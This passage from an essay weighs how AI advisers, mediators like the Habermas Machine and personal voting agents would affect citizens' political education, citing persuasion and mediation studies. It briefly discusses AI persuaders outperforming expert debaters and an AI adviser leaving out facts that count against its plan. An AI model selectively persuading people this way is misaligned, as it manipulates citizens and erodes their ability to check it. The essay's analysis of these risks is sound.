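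Even members who do think about an issue may be persuaded to adopt the adviser's position. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, report four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid time to prepare. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about a non-political subject did. The AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

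Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place, but they still lost to it. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters.

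Unlike an honest adviser, these systems were instructed to persuade. But they were told to do it by providing information, which a good adviser also does. A citizen may not be able to tell whether she is getting an explanation or one side's case, especially if she gets more facts than she can check. If the facts are true and fairly chosen, she has learned something, and Mill would have no complaint. But if the AI has left out facts that count against its plan, her opinion can't serve as an independent check on the AI, because it came from the AI.

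An assembly could limit how much its AI adviser writes and how fast. The adviser would still be as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, so the assembly might also want a second AI to argue the other side. Knowledge of the issue may also help a little, since the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who already knew more about the issue and 7.0 points among those who knew less.

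### Matters reserved for people

A society could also let an AI run pensions and hospitals but leave people in charge of some matters, such as parks, schools and local planning. This does well on the first three tests, because members of a parks board spend real money, have to work out how to spend it and, unlike members of a choir, can't choose their colleagues.

Reserved matters could also involve a large share of residents over time. Suppose a town of 20,000 people fills 200 places on its local boards by lot for two-year terms, which brings in 100 new members a year. If about 320 residents reach adulthood each year and nobody serves twice, roughly three in ten will serve at some point.

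Citizens will sometimes make worse decisions than the AI would. Reserving only minor matters for them limits the harm, but it brings back the dilemma of choosing between votes that matter and votes that can do no harm.

Minor matters are also where reformers want to try AI first. *Building Political Superintelligence* recommends testing AI agents in low-stakes settings such as school board meetings. Tessler and colleagues expect some of the most practical uses of AI mediation to be in neighbourhood associations and school boards. Mistakes there do little harm, which makes these settings sensible places to test AI. Human beginners need to practise on such decisions for the same reason, so they and the AI would compete for them.

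Somebody also has to decide which matters are local. A new flood wall protects one town but may send the water on to the next, so there is a good case for letting a regional AI decide where to build it. The following year there may be an equally good case for letting the AI make decisions about housing, and then schools. A higher authority can take local powers away even when people are used to having them, as happened when the Danish government merged its municipalities and when Michigan put managers in charge of Flint.

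Residents may also give the powers up themselves. Suppose the parks board overspends on a playground while the next town, where an AI runs the parks, stays under budget. A majority may then vote to hand their own parks to an AI, and each transfer leaves fewer people with the experience to oppose the next. A law could return every transferred power after five years unless residents vote again to give it up. But this would protect the boards only as long as enough people wanted to serve on them and could defend the law.

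### People choose the ends and AI finds the means

Minipublics could settle the values in Sætra's division of labour, in which people decide on values and AI works out policy. An American case described by Tessler and colleagues comes close to this, although it used open consultations instead of minipublics. In the early 2000s, critics complained that the rules for allocating donated kidneys might discriminate against older patients and overlook medical urgency. Patients, doctors and others affected argued about these trade-offs through many rounds of consultation, and a new algorithm now weighs ten factors. The participants shaped a technical system used for life-and-death choices, without having to allocate any kidneys themselves.

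The process took 20 years. Tessler and colleagues reasonably see this as a serious drawback, since patients had to live with the old rules in the meantime. But people probably learn more from returning to a hard question many times than from discussing it once, so a much faster process might teach them less.

On the first test, a minipublic's decision is real only if the AI has to follow it. On the second, members reason about values but get less practice weighing evidence. They also may not know what they want until they see the AI's plan, just as the residents learn how much they value their library only when it is about to close. Members should therefore be able to send the plan back, which would also give them more practice weighing evidence.

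Reber (2025), in *New Conditions for Philosophers to Catch the Wave of Citizen Deliberation*, proposes principles for judging AI in citizen participation. Two of his questions fit the educative argument well: whether participants can increase their capacities, and whether they stand by their proposals as if they would have to live under them. He complains that engineers have mostly built "improved surveys" instead of tools for deliberation.

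A minipublic does worst on the fourth test because so few people can sit on one. AI mediation is an attempt to remove that limit.

### The Habermas Machine

In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere published an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It writes statements that people with different views might all accept. In the trials, groups of up to five people used it as follows:

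1. Each person wrote a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, judging by the opinion that person had written. The system combined these predictions as if it were counting a ranked-choice election.
4. The group ranked the leading drafts, and each member wrote a critique of the winner.
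5. The system used the critiques to write new drafts. The members ranked these too, and then chose between the old winner and the new one.

A round on one question took about 15 minutes. According to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the 5,734 participants rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased than those of human mediators, and preferred them. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports that participants preferred the AI's statement in 56 per cent of cases, and that groups disagreed less after AI mediation but not after discussion without a mediator.

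The AI's advantage over human mediators is fairly small, so its main attraction is scale. A human mediator can't combine a thousand opinions. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI would look for common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. They warn that a statement written to please a very large group may be short and bland.

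### What the mediator learns to do

The participants did some of the work themselves by putting a view into words, reading a statement that reflected other people's views, and criticizing it. Tessler and colleagues report that participants often said they had learned about the issue and other viewpoints. But the participants never spoke to one another. Tessler and colleagues note that this may make people more candid but leaves little room for trust, empathy and reciprocity to develop.

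The mediator also took over finding a compromise, which may be the part of the work that teaches people most. Suppose a village is arguing about a wind farm. A farmer wants the rent, and his neighbour dreads the noise. If they argue in the village hall, he has to answer her objection face to face, and one of them may eventually suggest moving two turbines behind the hill. If they use a mediator, each writes a paragraph and the AI suggests moving the turbines. They may reach the same agreement sooner and with less ill feeling, but neither has practised finding a compromise, so they will need the mediator again for the next dispute.

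Agreement may also not be the right aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas himself did not make consensus the goal of deliberation. Reber adds that disagreements can be of high quality and are sometimes necessary. The trials measured agreement, but people who still disagree after an hour's argument may understand the other side much better than before. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post about the Habermas Machine, argues that AI should strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

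None of these studies tested how well participants could settle disputes afterwards without the AI mediator. Researchers could assign some groups to argue face to face and others to use the AI, then give every group a new dispute to settle without help. The groups that had used the AI might do worse, as did the pupils who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, although writing critiques takes more thought than copying answers.

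An AI could instead manage a conversation between people. Tessler and colleagues cite an earlier study of video discussions in which an AI moderator made sure everyone had a chance to speak. Participants rated these discussions about as highly as those with human moderators. Tessler and colleagues also point out that only people who take part in a deliberation get its educative benefits, so cheaper moderation could spread those benefits to many more people. If the 1,000 residents talked to each other at their tables and the AI only passed their conclusions up, everyone would meet nine other people, some of whom would probably disagree with them.

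### A bot for every citizen

Even mediated deliberation is limited by people's time. Hidalgo's proposal would remove this limit by having personal bots negotiate with each other on citizens' behalf. Lavi (2025), in *One Person, One Bot*, presents a similar plan as a return to direct democracy. Each citizen would have an AI agent that knows her political views and votes on every proposed law. She would decide how much freedom to give it and could step in at any time.

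Lavi recognises that people may give opinions on a whim when they are not responsible for the results, and would protect basic principles with a constitution that is hard to change. That would limit the damage, but people would still lack the responsibility that Mill thought they learn from. Being able to override her own agent also gives a citizen very little control, because she changes one vote among millions and the other agents still decide the outcome.

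A small public trial suggests that people seldom correct an AI agent that takes part in discussions for them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a website where each user's agent interviews her, keeps notes on her views and then joins discussions on its own. It writes her opinion, ranks possible group statements and may draft one. She can correct any of this, and a weekly email shows her something her agent has done. Of the 91 people whose agents on the site had submitted an opinion, only 8 had ever revised one. The others may have been content with what their agents wrote, or may not have read it.

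There are signs that they should have read it. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, opinions that agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suspect that the opinions partly reflected the language model's tendencies. Only 33 of the opinions came from topic interviews, so the comparison is rough. But if the model does make the agents sound alike, citizens also miss some of the disagreement they could learn from.

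Better agents would not solve the educational problem. Low and colleagues cite Jarrett and others (2025), who say that a good digital representative should lead to the same collective outcome as the person it represents would have. If an agent did this perfectly, its owner would not have to think about the question and would learn nothing from the process. Low and colleagues acknowledge that the human is absent while the agents deliberate, and that nobody knows whether such a system can change the people it represents.

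*Building Political Superintelligence* gives a hopeful account of such agents but also describes their weaknesses. Their values can drift as they work, and the company that runs the model can change how they behave. In one experiment, an AI's advice on how to vote at shareholder meetings matched that of professional advisers quite well, but small changes in a proposal's wording could reverse it.

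The essay also suggests a use for agents that would help participation educate citizens. An agent could follow the city council and the school board and alert its owner to upcoming decisions that affect her. A father who hears on Monday that the board will discuss his daughter's school on Thursday can go and speak. If his agent votes for him instead, he may never know the meeting took place.

### Flying by hand

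Citizens could stay in practice by governing without AI at set times, as airline pilots sometimes fly by hand so that they can take over when the autopilot fails. A town might let an AI draw up four out of every five budgets and have its council write the fifth without AI, and the council's budget would be binding.

A town can control the cost of this fairly easily. Suppose that in a town of 20,000 people, the AI's budget is worth £1 million more than the council's. If the council wrote every fifth budget without the AI, it would cost the town an average of £200,000 a year, or £10 a resident. The town could start with budgets for services where mistakes are easy to fix, such as road repairs, and leave emergency care to the AI.

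Elster might object that the council would be governing for the sake of practice. But it would still be spending real money, and its members would be aiming at more than self-improvement, because the town needs people who can take over. Lifeboat crews train for the same reason, and their training is still taken seriously.

The comparison with pilots is weaker in other ways. An examiner can tell a good landing from a bad one, but people disagree about what a good budget is. Pilots also learn to fly before they rely on an autopilot, whereas a councillor elected after the AI arrived would need teaching as well as practice. The town might therefore pair new members with those who wrote the last budget by hand, though many of them will have moved away or died if the gap between handwritten budgets is much longer than five years.

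Councillors might also cheat, as some participants did in trial runs of the coding experiment. To guard against this, they could do some of the work in open meetings, where others could watch. A more serious threat is that residents will compare the fifth budget with the other four and ask why they should accept it. The council could reply that the exercise also tests the AI, because people who have just worked through the accounts are more likely to notice the mistakes it has been making.

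### The proposals compared

These ratings are judgments about how each proposal would probably work, since most of them remain untried.

| Proposal | Is the decision real? | Do citizens do the reasoning? | Do they meet people who disagree? | Do many take part? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advises, people decide | Yes | Only if they don't defer to the AI | Yes in an assembly, no in a private chat | Few in a parliament, many in a referendum |
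| Some matters reserved for people | Yes, but on a limited range of matters | Yes | Yes | A large minority over a lifetime, if boards choose members by lot |
| Minipublics choose ends, AI finds means | Only if the AI has to follow them | Yes about values, less about evidence | Yes | Few |
| AI mediates large deliberations | Only if the result binds somebody | Partly, because the AI drafts the compromise | Only through the mediator, unless people also talk directly | Potentially very many |
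| Personal agents vote or negotiate | Yes, but the agents make it | Hardly at all | No | Nearly everyone in name, few in practice |
| People govern without AI at set times | Yes | Yes, if they don't cheat | Yes, if they decide together | Depends on which bodies do it |
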